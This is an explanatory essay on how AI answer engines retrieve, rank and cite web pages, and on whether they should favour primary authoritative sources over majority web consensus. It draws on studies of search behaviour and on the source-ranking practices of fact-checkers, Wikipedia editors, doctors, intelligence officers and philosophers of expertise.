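# Should AI assistants weight primary authoritative sources over aggregated web consensus?

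## How an AI assistant turns web pages into an answer

An answer engine is a search tool or assistant that writes one answer from web pages instead of only listing links. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity do this when they search the web, as do AI Overviews, the summaries Google began placing at the top of its results pages in 2024. A language model, a program trained on a very large body of text, writes the answer from pages that separate software selects. When pages disagree, as they often do, some step in this process determines which version reaches the user, whether or not an engineer planned it.

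Suppose someone asks an assistant when a drug was approved. The regulator's public register gives 12 March. Ten other web pages, including news stories, health portals and an investor's blog, give 15 March. Those pages may have copied an error from one another, or a clerk may have mistyped the date in the register, and the assistant can't tell which from the eleven pages. It can give the register's date, the other pages' date, or both.

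A primary source is the original record of an event, decision, dataset or statement. For example, a signed lease is the primary source for what a tenant pays. A secondary source reports, interprets or assesses primary sources, as a newspaper article about a court ruling does. An authoritative source has the competence, access or official role to settle a particular claim, and it doesn't have to be primary. An X-ray image is the original record of an injured wrist, but the radiologist's report is the authoritative source on whether the bone is broken. The register is both primary and authoritative for the drug's approval date, because the regulator that approved the drug also keeps the register.

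Web consensus is the answer that most retrieved or indexed pages give, whatever their origin. If eight of ten travel sites list a museum as open on Mondays, that is the web consensus, even if all eight copied the same old guidebook. Source weighting means letting the identity or type of a source change how much its claim counts, as when a visitor believes the museum's own website over the eight travel sites. An assistant has to decide whether the museum's website should outweigh the eight sites, whether the eight should outweigh the museum's website, or whether the answer should depend on something else, such as where the sites got the opening hours.

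### Memory and the search query

The model starts with what it learned in training. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review of the technique of having a model answer from fetched documents, that this knowledge freezes when training ends and can be incomplete, wrong or out of date. If the training text included several of the ten articles but not the register, the model may favour 15 March before it opens a page.

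An AI assistant may answer without opening a web page. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, separates requests that call for a search (recent events, current prices, facts about companies or people that may have changed) from requests that Claude answers directly, such as established facts and basic science. A drug approved last week belongs in the first group. A drug approved in 1998 could easily fall in the second, and Claude would then answer without checking the drug register. Tang and colleagues warn that models judge the limits of their own knowledge poorly. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers that search-enabled systems gave in March and April 2025. The logs showed no fetched page for 34% of Gemini's answers and 24% of GPT-4o's. Those models are long out of date, and the logs may omit some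 visits, so the shares are no guide to current products.

If the system does search, it usually rewrites the question first. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might send a search provider the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reviewing the results, a narrower one about a single drug candidate. In Google's version, called query fan-out, the model generates several related queries at once, so a question about a lawn full of weeds also leads to a search for the best herbicides.

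For the drug, a query that names the regulator will tend to bring up the register, while one worded like news coverage will tend to bring up news coverage. According to Tang and colleagues, a bad rewrite produces no visible error, because the system still returns an answer, only a weaker one. A system that searches once cannot recover from it. Newer systems let the model choose its next search based on what it has already read, so they could at least search for the register after finding two different dates. Anthropic's documentation puts typical use at one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for comparative research.

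### Which pages the model gets to read

Retrieval is the step in which the system fetches pages for the model to read before it answers. It draws on an index, a searchable store of pages that a crawler has already visited, so a page outside the index cannot be retrieved, however authoritative it is. Google's AI features can show a page only if it is in Google's index and eligible to appear with a snippet. OpenAI asks site owners to allow its search crawler. A crawler may be unable to collect entries from a register that displays them only after someone fills in a search form.

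Publishers can also ask crawlers to stay away through a robots.txt file, a list of instructions that crawlers follow voluntarily. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on news sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers reputable and on sites that it classes as sources of misinformation. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler in 2025, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites in 2025. Some of the barred crawlers gather training text and others fetch pages for live answers, so the gap can affect both what a model learns in training and what it retrieves. Answer engines can still reach some reputable reporting, because the average reputable site named only 15.5 of the 63 AI crawlers on the study's list, and several large publishers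 have licensed their articles to OpenAI, according to *Answer Engines Redefine Search* in Communications of the ACM.

The system then ranks the passages, and Tang and colleagues describe two basic ways to score them against a query. Sparse retrieval looks for the same words, while dense retrieval turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and scores how close the lists are. Many systems combine the two, then have a second model reorder the best candidates. All of these methods measure how well a passage fits the query, and a sentence with the wrong approval date fits about as well as one with the right date. Ten articles also have more chances to match the query's wording than the register, which has only one.

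Commercial engines add signals of quality. Google's guide for website owners says that its AI features depend on its core ranking systems, which favour high-quality content, and on separate systems that block spam. OpenAI refers to multiple factors meant to help users find relevant, reliable information. Some source weighting therefore probably happens at this step, but neither document lists the factors, so outsiders cannot tell how much.

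Answer engines often cite different websites from those on the ordinary results page. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 1,000 consumer questions, such as "best smartphones", to four AI systems and compared the websites they cited with Google's top ten results. On average, the sites that appeared in both lists made up between 4.0% (GPT-4o) and 15.2% (Perplexity) of all the sites in either list. Shopping questions are very different from questions a drug register could answer, but *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) also found a difference across many kinds of trending searches, where 29.8% of the sites cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results.

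Ranking would matter less if the model read everything. Ryen White of Microsoft Research told Communications of the ACM that a list of ten links suits human limits, and that a model could process hundreds or thousands of documents with no ranking at all. But Tang and colleagues write that the more text a system gives a model, the more easily the model overlooks what is in the middle. Systems therefore still have to select documents, and a register ranked eleventh may be left out.

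### Reading, writing and citing

Even a page that is selected seldom reaches the model whole, because systems cut pages into passages and often trim those further. With newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude writes and runs code that filters the results before it reads them. Each result includes an address, a title, the date of the last update and the text. Anthropic's documentation lists no field for the kind of source, so the model has to infer from the address and wording whether a page is a regulator's register or a blog. Developers can also set a list of allowed or blocked websites. If the list allowed only the regulator's site, a search on the drug question would return only the regulator's pages.

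The model then combines the pages with its own memory. Chen and colleagues tested which has more influence, using only GPT-4o. They gave the model web snippets and had it rank products or firms, then swapped two names throughout the snippets and had it rank them again. Rankings of well-known things, such as family SUVs, moved by 2.60 places on average, and rankings of obscure ones, such as family lawyers in Toronto, moved by 4.63. The researchers conclude that memory dominates for familiar subjects and the retrieved text for unfamiliar ones. That may well be right, but shuffling the order of the snippets moved the rankings almost as far (2.30 and 4.15 places), so a good part of the movement was instability. When the model was told to use only the snippets, shuffling moved the obscure rankings by just 0.46 places. For a famous drug, the date the model remembers may act as a twelfth source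 alongside the eleven pages.

According to Tang and colleagues, the default method is to put the question and the passages together in the model's input and let it write the answer. No separate component in this design compares the two dates. Any preference the model has for the register's date or the date that appears ten times comes from its training and its instructions.

The assistant also chooses which pages to cite. In Anthropic's worked example, it answers a question about the birth of the mathematician Claude Shannon by searching for "claude shannon birth date". The search returns a Wikipedia article, and the answer links to the article and includes up to 150 characters of its text. The user gets a birth date from an encyclopedia but doesn't see the original record. Systems may also read more pages than they cite. Strauss and colleagues found that Perplexity's models visited about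 ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four.

A cited page may have contributed little to the answer. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), Zhang, He and Yao, independent researchers who study how websites gain visibility in AI answers, scored each cited page partly by how much of its wording appeared in the answer. ChatGPT cited the fewest pages, 6.88 per question against 16.35 for Perplexity, yet its cited pages scored about four times as high. Shared wording is only a rough proxy for influence, but an answer about the drug could still list the register as a source yet give the articles' date.

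### One answer in place of a list

A conventional results page lets readers see the conflict between sources. Someone who scans ten links may see 12 March in one snippet and 15 March in the others, and wonder why. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes a shift from navigation, in which people choose among sources, to synthesis, in which they read a single answer. If that answer gives the date as 15 March, readers won't see that the sources disagree unless the system mentions it.

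Few people click the sources cited in AI Overviews. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports clicks on cited sources in about 1% of visits to AI Overviews, based on a month of browsing data from 900 US users. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center analysis in which users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when a summary appeared and in 15% when none did. This is only an association, since the questions that trigger a summary may need fewer clicks anyway. Agarwal and Sen addressed this problem with a field experiment, which *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes as involving 1,000 users over two weeks. Xu and colleagues report that clicks on ordinary results fell by 38% in that experiment.

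*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) measured how a wrong AI overview above search results affects people who search for medical answers. The researchers asked each of 261 people one of three medical questions, such as whether traction helps lower back pain, and took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which systematically assess medical trials. One group searched with a plain list of links. Another saw the same kind of list below an AI overview that was deliberately wrong. A third group also had a chatbot that coached them in judging sources. With the plain list, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% with the wrong overview. The share who opened any result was also lower with the overview, at 64.2% compared with 85.2%. Confidence was nearly the same, at 5.33 with the plain list and 5.27 with the overview on a seven-point scale. Because the overview was wrong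 by design, the trial doesn't show how often such errors occur. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) found a similar pattern in shopping decisions. People with an AI search tool worked faster and chose about as well as those using traditional search when the tool was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong.

People also follow web consensus when they read a list of links, so a list doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In the trial by Bink and colleagues, there were about twice as many snippets with the answer yes as with the answer no. Across all three groups, 89.4% of people were right about the one treatment that works, but only 41.7% and 32.6% were right about the two that don't. One participant said they could see from the results page, without clicking, that most of the websites said yes. A list does still give people the chance to notice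 a page that disagrees.

Aral and colleagues report that reference links raised people's trust in AI answers even when the links were wrong or invented, in an experiment with 4,927 US participants (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). OpenAI advises users to open the cited source, and to turn to an authoritative one when accuracy matters, but the click data suggest that few will.

Which date the assistant prints therefore matters a great deal, and there are two opposing worries about how it should choose. Anyone with enough web pages can manufacture a consensus, so an assistant that follows the majority will repeat whatever someone has planted most widely. But official sources can be wrong, can be controlled by interests they should be independent of, or can shut out people who have something true to report, so an assistant that always defers to them will spread their errors and exclusions.

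## How fact-checkers, historians and encyclopedia editors rank sources

People who check information for a living had to choose between official records and widespread reports long before answer engines existed. Several professions have published their rules for this, and the rules conflict. A fact-checker who wants to know when a regulator approved a drug should check the regulator's register, but a doctor who wants to know whether the drug works should usually start somewhere other than the original trial.

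### Fact-checkers prefer the original record

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), based at the Poynter journalism institute in Florida, maintains a code of principles for organisations that publish non-partisan fact checks. The IFCN's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* reports that 141 organisations in 71 countries answered a survey in February 2026. They made up 77.5% of the code's signatories, so the network has about 182 members. Independent assessors judge each applicant against 31 criteria, and an organisation cannot join if a state or political party controls its editorial work.

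The IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* requires signatories to use the best available primary sources wherever suitable ones exist, and to explain why if they use a secondary source. They must check every key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one is relevant. They must also give readers enough detail to repeat the check, and disclose any interest that might affect a source's accuracy, such as a drug company's stake in a trial of its own product.

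A primary source can be untrustworthy. *Sourcing and Record Keeping*, part of a course for fact-checkers, lists diaries and autobiographies among primary sources and warns that their writers may lie or leave out context. The IFCN's *The full text of the five key principles* (2025) commits signatories to checking any contestable source against others. For example, a prime minister's memoir is the original record of what the prime minister chose to write, but it may be a poor guide to whether a colleague threatened to resign.

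*How we fact check* describes the routine at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Its checkers first work out exactly what someone claimed, including the assumption behind it, because a correct figure can support a misleading point. They usually ask the person who made the claim for evidence, then gather a wide range of sources and consult outside experts on subjects they don't know well. A second researcher reviews every article before it appears.

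Full Fact's checkers link to primary sources wherever possible, and they prefer data tables and legal documents to press releases or summaries of statistical reports. The same government office may publish both a table and a press release, but a press officer chooses which numbers go in the release. The office might announce that burglary has fallen by a fifth since 2015, while the table shows that it rose in each of the past two years.

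The charity also aims for at least two sources for the central claim of each check. A second source helps only if it is independent, meaning that it reached the claim by a separate route and would not share the first source's error. Ten newspapers that print the same news agency report count as one source. Neither the IFCN's criteria nor Full Fact's page spells this out, so a careless checker could meet the two-source rule with two reports that repeat the same mistake.

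### Checking material that spreads online

Viral posts often have no record to check them against. Urbani's *Verifying online information* lists five checks for such material. The guide comes from First Draft, a now-closed organisation that trained journalists to deal with misinformation. For a video of long queues at Chicago's O'Hare airport, a journalist would ask whether it is the original, who filmed it, when, where, and why.

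Urbani treats the check on provenance, the chain by which a claim or image reached a page from its origin, as the most important. If a video is a copy, the person who posted it may not have filmed it, and the date of the post may be years after the events it shows. Urbani also advises journalists to ask whether the event happened before starting any of the five checks. If nobody has reported problems at O'Hare, there may be little point in identifying who filmed a video of them. Even after these checks, the result is seldom certain, and Urbani compares the work to a detective's board of clues.

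Mike Caulfield, who teaches people how to judge online information, designed a shorter procedure for students. It replaced checklists such as the CRAAP test, in which a reader checks one page for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. According to *SIFT*, a history of the method on his website, Caulfield argued that these criteria came from how librarians choose books for a collection and work poorly on the open web.

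In *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, Caulfield (2019) advises readers to stop first and ask whether they know the website and its reputation. If they don't, they should hold off reading or sharing until they do. The next step is to investigate the source, which may take only a minute. A video about the benefits of milk means something different once the viewer knows the dairy industry made it, although the industry could still be right.

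The next step is to find better coverage. If a group called the Save the Koalas Foundation announces that koalas are extinct, Caulfield suggests that readers may do best to ignore the foundation and look for the best available source on koalas, or scan several sources to see what experts think. Finally, readers trace claims, quotations and images to their original context, for instance by checking whether a research paper found what an article about it reports.

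Caulfield therefore uses agreement among experts, which may differ from the web consensus, as a starting point that readers don't have to accept. In March 2026 Caulfield published a version of the method for people who use AI tools. In *projects*, Caulfield names its three moves as "get it in, track it down, follow up" and describes AI as "a portal, not a portrait", which suggests that users should go through an AI answer to its sources.

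### A viral claim checked in two ways

One of Urbani's examples is the headline "Pope Endorses Donald Trump", which spread before the 2016 US election. The story began on WTOE 5 News, a website named like a local television station that described itself as a fantasy news site. According to the article, the Vatican had released a statement from Pope Francis, and news outlets around the world were reporting it. Other websites copied the story.

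A journalist who applies the five checks might start from one of the copies and search for a distinctive sentence, which leads back to WTOE 5 News. Looking for the author, the journalist finds a site that describes itself as fantasy, and looking for the place, finds no television station behind the name. The original dates from July 2016, so the copies that circulated in the autumn were not new. The motive was probably advertising income, which grows with each visit.

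A student using SIFT to check a headline that says the pope has endorsed an American candidate stops and looks up the unfamiliar website, and soon finds the site's description of itself. The student then searches for coverage by a major news agency. A papal endorsement would lead the news in most countries, so the absence of any such report means the story is almost certainly false. Finally, the student tries to trace the quotation to the Vatican's own publications and doesn't find it there.

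Both procedures expose the story, but someone could complete all five checks on the website without asking whether the pope had endorsed anybody, which is a good reason to check the event first, as Urbani advises. Readers using SIFT check the claim sooner, but the shortcut works only for events that would attract attention. The lack of news agency reports is strong evidence against a papal endorsement, but would be very weak evidence against a vote in a village council. Counting pages would have failed here because each copy added to the total without adding any evidence.

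### How fact-checkers, historians and students read websites

SIFT draws on a study of what fact-checkers do when nobody gives them a procedure. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) observed 45 people as they judged live websites and searched for information: ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and university posts, and 25 first-year Stanford students. The participants thought aloud while the researchers recorded their screens. The study also appeared in an academic journal as *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*.

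Historians judge documents by asking who wrote them and in what circumstances. Earlier research cited by Wineburg and McGrew found that mathematicians deliberately ignore a paper's author, while historians speculate at length about who the author was and what he or she represented. One might therefore expect historians to judge web sources well.

In one task, participants compared articles about school bullying from two medical groups. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has an estimated 200 to 500 members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Historians often thought both were reliable, and 60% of the students chose the College. Seven historians pointed to the references at the end of the College's article as a sign of quality.

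The fact-checkers left the College's page after an average of 32 seconds. One left after eight seconds, searched for the College's name and read about the split on Wikipedia. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others say about it. Most of the historians read vertically, judging the page by its own contents.

Another task used minimumwage.com, which published an article arguing that higher wages would raise food prices and cost jobs. The site belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a non-profit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and the institute, but neither website mentions the firm. Every fact-checker discovered the firm, as did six historians and 40% of the students.

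Participants also had five minutes to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine school students who sued California over its protections for teachers' jobs. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur. One historian opened the original court brief, as historians learn to do. He spent nearly three minutes on it, but it didn't mention Welch, and he ran out of time. One fact-checker also began looking for court records, then decided that press reports would be more useful. She found Welch's name on Wikipedia and confirmed it in the Washington Post.

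The average scores were as follows.

| Task | Maximum | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the College's website | 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Describe the Academy's website | 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Find out who is behind minimumwage.com | 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Find and confirm who paid for the lawsuit | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Fact-checkers, whose professional code puts primary sources first, thus relied on secondary sources to judge other sources. This was reasonable because an institute's website, though the original record of how the institute describes itself, is written by the party with the strongest motive to leave out its funder. The court brief was a primary source for the legal argument but not for the question, which was about money.

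The groups were small and had limited time, and Wineburg and McGrew accept that other websites or a larger sample might have given different results. Two of the historians read much as the fact-checkers did. The scoring also favoured the fact-checkers' habits. In the lawsuit task, someone who found the right name only on a questionable website earned one point out of four, so the scores partly measure agreement with the researchers' own ranking of sources. Students were the fastest to find Welch, averaging 1 minute 42 seconds against 2 minutes 8 seconds for the fact-checkers. These limitations explain the minimumwage.com result less well, since four of the ten historians never found out who was behind the site.

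Checking claims about the past against the original records, as historians do, still works. Wineburg and McGrew describe a Virginia schoolbook which claimed that thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy in the American Civil War, some of them in two battalions under General Stonewall Jackson. Its author told the Washington Post that she had done her research on the internet, using sources that included the website of the Sons of Confederate Veterans. But Jackson died in May 1863, and the only Confederate document on drafting Black soldiers dates from 1865, seventeen days before General Lee surrendered. A textbook usually ranks well above a heritage group's website, but this textbook's claim was no more reliable than the websites its author had used.

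### Why Wikipedia prefers secondary sources

Wikipedia's editors follow a rule that looks like the reverse of the fact-checkers'. Under the site's no original research policy, articles should rest mainly on reliable secondary sources, and to a lesser extent on primary sources and on works such as other encyclopedias. Editors may use a primary source only for plain statements of fact that any educated person could confirm by looking at it. For example, they can take a track listing from a record label or describe a novel's plot from the novel itself. They can't interpret the source, and they shouldn't base a whole article on it.

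The restriction makes sense for an encyclopedia that anyone can edit. Readers usually have no way to judge an editor's expertise, so editors rely on the judgement of published authors whose work other people have checked. Wikipedia's rule of thumb is that a publication becomes more reliable as more people check its facts and scrutinise its writing.

Editors also may not combine sources to suggest a conclusion that appears in none of them. The policy illustrates this with two facts about the United Nations: its stated aim is to maintain peace, and there have been 160 wars since its creation. Writing that the UN seeks peace "but" there have been 160 wars implies that it failed, while writing that there have been "only" 160 implies that it succeeded. Either conclusion would be unsourced even if both facts had good sources. Answer engines combine statements from different pages all the time,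 and a reader can't easily tell whether a conclusion came from a source or from the way the model combined the statements.

Whether a source is primary depends on the statement it is used to support. A military historian's book about the Second World War is a secondary source on the war, but a primary source on the author's service in it. Wikipedia also counts breaking news stories as primary sources, so editors should treat a report filed on the night of a fire with the same care as a witness's account. Software that labeled whole websites as primary or secondary would therefore often misclassify them.

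Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales has said that a view held by an extremely small minority doesn't belong in the encyclopedia, whether or not it is true, except perhaps in a side article. Editors thus accept that they will sometimes repeat an error until reliable publications correct it. They also follow a majority, but they count only publications already judged reliable.

### Why doctors prefer reviews to single trials

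Evidence-based medicine, which means choosing treatments according to the best current research, also ranks a type of secondary source highest. *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article* traces the movement to Archie Cochrane, a Scottish doctor who complained in 1972 that many treatments doctors believed in had no support from randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to a treatment or a comparison group by chance.

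Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council publishes a ranking of medical evidence, and *Effectiveness of Pilates exercise in treating people with chronic low back pain* uses a modified version. Systematic reviews of randomised trials come first, followed by single randomised trials, weaker comparisons between groups, and finally reports on a series of patients without a comparison group. A systematic review gathers the studies that meet stated criteria and assesses them together. In a guide for students, the University of Exeter classes such reviews as secondary research because they analyse other people's studies.

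A single trial can mislead. Suppose twenty teams test a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of finding an effect by luck. On average, one team will report that the drug works. Anyone who reads only that team's paper will reach the wrong conclusion from an honest primary source, while a reviewer who finds all twenty papers can see that only one was positive. The reviewer's count is informative because each paper reports a separate experiment, whereas twenty news stories about the positive trial would all report the same one.

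Wiki Education's *Why these sourcing requirements?* adds a practical reason for Wikipedia's preference for medical reviews. Scientists disprove or ignore many studies, but nothing on the papers warns an editor of this. Review writers sort through them. Wiki Education, which supports the use of Wikipedia in teaching, also points out that scientists write research papers for one another, not as health advice.

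A high place in the ranking doesn't make a review trustworthy. The Pilates researchers graded each review no higher than the weakest type of study it included. Many reviewers also use GRADE, which rates how certain a body of evidence is. According to *Integration of evidence-based research and practice in preventive and pediatric dentistry*, GRADE takes account of bias, imprecise or inconsistent results, evidence that bears only indirectly on the question, and the tendency of some results to go unpublished. A well-conducted review of poor studies can still end with very low certainty. *Evidence-Based Medicine and Good Clinical Practice in Research* advises paediatricians to start searching at the top of the ranking, but treats the ranking as a general guide.

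### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence officers and NATO forces use the Admiralty code, which gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source the officer can't judge. The numbers are 1 (confirmed by other independent sources), 2 (probably true), 3 (possibly true), 4 (doubtful), 5 (improbable) and 6 (the officer can't judge whether the information is true).

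With two grades, an officer can record that a good source has passed on something doubtful. The officer might give B4 to an unlikely rumour from an informant who has been right for years, and E1 to a habitual liar's tip that matches satellite photographs and a second witness's account. The story about the pope would get E5.

The regulator's register from the earlier example would deserve an A for approval dates. If the ten articles that give 15 March all copied one news agency, they count as one source of lower quality, and the register's date of 12 March might still rate A2. If the regulator's signed approval letter and the company's announcement on the day both give 15 March, the entry might fall to A4, because a clerk probably mistyped it. The register would keep its A, since one typing error doesn't make it unreliable for other drugs. An answer engine that gave each website a single trust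 score could not downgrade the entry without downgrading the whole register. But the code gives little guidance on choosing grades, and two officers may mean different things by "usually reliable".

### Where the procedures agree and where they conflict

The professions would largely agree on how to check the drug's approval date. A fact-checker would open the register, and so could a Wikipedia editor, because a date is a plain fact that any reader can confirm. An intelligence officer would ask where the ten articles got their date. All of them would trace the date to its origin and look for independent confirmation, rather than accept 15 March simply because more pages give it.

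They would also agree that the right source depends on the claim. Much of the apparent conflict between primary and secondary sources disappears once the question is specific. The register can settle when the regulator approved the drug, but it is a poor source on how well the drug works compared with its rivals. For that, a doctor or a Wikipedia editor would look for a systematic review. The IFCN's preference for primary sources seems to point to the original trials, but it applies only where suitable ones exist, and a fact-checker could reasonably explain that a single trial is unsuitable for a question about all the evidence.

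Fact-checkers and Wikipedia editors still differ on who may interpret new evidence. Suppose the regulator publishes a table of side effects that nobody has analysed yet. A fact-checker at Full Fact can study it, consult an expert and publish a conclusion after a colleague has reviewed it. A Wikipedia editor can copy figures from the table but has to wait for someone else to publish an analysis. An AI assistant can interpret the table within seconds, but usually nobody reviews its answer first, and a later correction may never reach the person who read it. That is a reason for assistants to use primary sources freely for dates and figures but to be more cautious about drawing new conclusions from them.

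The procedures also take different amounts of time. A systematic review can take months, while the fact-checker who left the College's page after eight seconds reached a sound judgement of it in under two minutes. The fact-checkers still used several sources, visiting six websites on average before they concluded that minimumwage.com represented corporate interests. An assistant may read several pages after a single search, but it will miss what the fact-checkers found by leaving the page if it looks up only the claim and not the organisation that published it.

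## What makes a source authoritative for a claim

The term "primary authoritative source" combines at least four qualities. Closeness is how directly a source took part in an event, saw it or recorded it. Competence is the ability to answer certain kinds of questions correctly. Official standing is an office or legal duty that gives a source's statements weight, as a referee's role does in a football match. Honesty is the willingness to report what one knows without lying, leaving things out or favouring a convenient answer.

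*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a study of how AI agents respond to pressure from users, draws on psychological research into epistemic vigilance, the ways people avoid being misinformed by others. People judge whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits what they already know. A source's closeness to the facts matters mainly because it gives the source a chance to know them. Official standing can matter for a further reason, which is that it sometimes makes a claim true. A drug is approved because the regulator approved it, so the regulator can't be wrong about the approval in the way it can be wrong about whether the drug works. Its record of the approval can still contain errors, such as a mistyped date.

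### Four hard cases

Suppose a drug company announces that its new pill cut heart attacks by 30% in a trial, and that it plans to start selling the pill in September. The press release is the original record of the announcement, and it is authoritative on the planned launch because the company decides when to launch. The company also knows more about the trial than anyone else, but it earns more if people believe the pill works, and it chooses which results to announce. An assistant can cite the press release to say that the company reported a 30% reduction, but it needs a better source to say that the pill cuts heart attacks by 30%.

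An army's count of its own dead is harder to judge. The army has the names, employs people to count them and publishes the official figure, but a low figure protects morale. Suppose the army reports 2,000 deaths, while volunteers have collected 5,000 names from obituaries and gravestones. The volunteers have no official standing and have probably missed many deaths, yet if most of their names are genuine, the army's figure is far too low. Anyone can check the volunteers' list name by name. The army may still be the best source for a particular soldier's rank, which it has little reason to misreport.

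Eyewitnesses are close to an event but may still be unreliable sources on it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a listener sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. A juror can likewise consider whether other people place a witness at the scene, and how good the witness's eyesight is, without having any opinion about the crime. Even an honest witness with good eyesight may be right about the colour of a car and wrong about its speed. An engineer who measures the skid marks the next morning is probably a better source on the speed, even though the engineer didn't see the car moving.

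A later review can also correct an original report. Suppose doctors test a drug in a trial and report that it prevents strokes, but reviewers later obtain the patient records and find eleven strokes that the report left out. The reviewers' count deserves more trust, even though they weren't there and hold no official position, because they worked from the same records and had less at stake in the result. The trial report remains the right source for what the doctors originally claimed. Reviewers make mistakes too, so an assistant should look for a reply from the doctors before treating the matter as settled.

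### Authority belongs to a source and a claim together

Each of these sources can settle some claims and not others. Thomas Grundmann builds this into his definition of an expert in *Preemptive Authority*. One person is an expert on a subject relative to another if the first judges it more reliably by using the subject's own methods and the relevant information. An astrophysicist can predict a comet's return far better than a layperson can, but is no better at seeing that it has come back once it is visible, so even "authority on comets" is too broad a label.

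A website can be authoritative for one claim and less so for another. A health ministry's site might publish the national vaccination schedule, which the ministry sets, beside a claim that the minister's reforms have cut waiting times, an effect the ministry has a motive to exaggerate. A single score for the whole site would hide this difference, so an answer engine has to assess each claim separately, based on who decided or observed what it describes, who has the skill to judge it, and who gains if people believe it.

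Under Grundmann's definition, whether a source is an authority also depends on who is asking. A language model trained on many medical textbooks may be more reliable on back pain than a physiotherapy blog it retrieves, but have no information about a drug approved last week. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that some AI systems could themselves count as authorities because they are more reliable than their users in certain areas. If so, a model has less reason than a layperson to defer to the blog, but both depend on the regulator for information about the new drug.

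### The argument for deferring to authority

The case for deference depends on three premises: some sources are better informed about a subject than a layperson or a model is, the layperson or model can identify those sources, and deferring to them leads to fewer errors than judging alone.

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, disputes that experts' knowledge makes their judgments more accurate. He cites evidence that experts who judge under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices and are prone to much the same biases. Goldman accepts that some credentialed experts may know little, and cites a book that casts doubt on the expertise of mental health professionals. But he points out that the engineers who landed a spacecraft on the moon had to choose one series of steps from countless possibilities, so luck can't explain their success.

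Both can be right because they describe different tasks. A regulator looking up an approval date in its own files faces little uncertainty, while a finance ministry predicting next year's inflation faces a lot. Mizrahi's objection is a good reason not to present an official forecast as settled fact, but it barely weakens the case for trusting an official record.

Goldman traces the question of whether outsiders can identify experts to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, since the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a layperson can lack those reasons and still have grounds to think that the expert has good ones. For example, a patient who can't read a scan may know that the radiologist read the last twenty scans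 correctly.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help a layperson choose between two rival experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, third parties' assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. A model can check all of these to some extent, but not equally well.

A layperson usually can't test experts' technical premises, but can notice when one expert answers every objection while another leaves several unanswered. Goldman considers this a fair sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He warns that quick, smooth answers may only reflect practice at debating.

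Models can follow technical arguments that most laypeople can't, but they are worse at judging how much the evidence should count. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gave models results from published biology experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a randomly chosen supported hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsupported one about three times in four. But their probabilities were so badly calibrated that their overall scores were not significantly better than the score from always answering 50%. The models also changed their estimates more than the evidence justified. Training a smaller open model on this task largely corrected its calibration, so the weakness may be fixable.

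*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models detect impossible numbers in an argument. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gave their own estimate. In some versions, an analyst described a sensible method and gave a range of 72% to 78%, based on 2,400 accounts. In others, the range was 74.97% to 75.03%, which is far too narrow for so few accounts. When the other sources all disagreed with the analyst, adding impossible statistics increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones, averaged over three subjects. The same models detected the impossible range at least 95% of the time when reviewing the analyst's claim by itself.

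The models sometimes lacked the skill to detect errors. In a marketing example with a subtler statistical flaw, no model identified the flaw more than 23% of the time, even in isolation. A checklist of errors to look for reduced several models' reliance on the impossible figures, but often reduced their reliance on valid ones too. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, but that description seems too harsh for GPT-5.4. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the analyst), its reliance on the analyst fell by 0.22 when the figures were impossible and by only 0.04 when they were valid.

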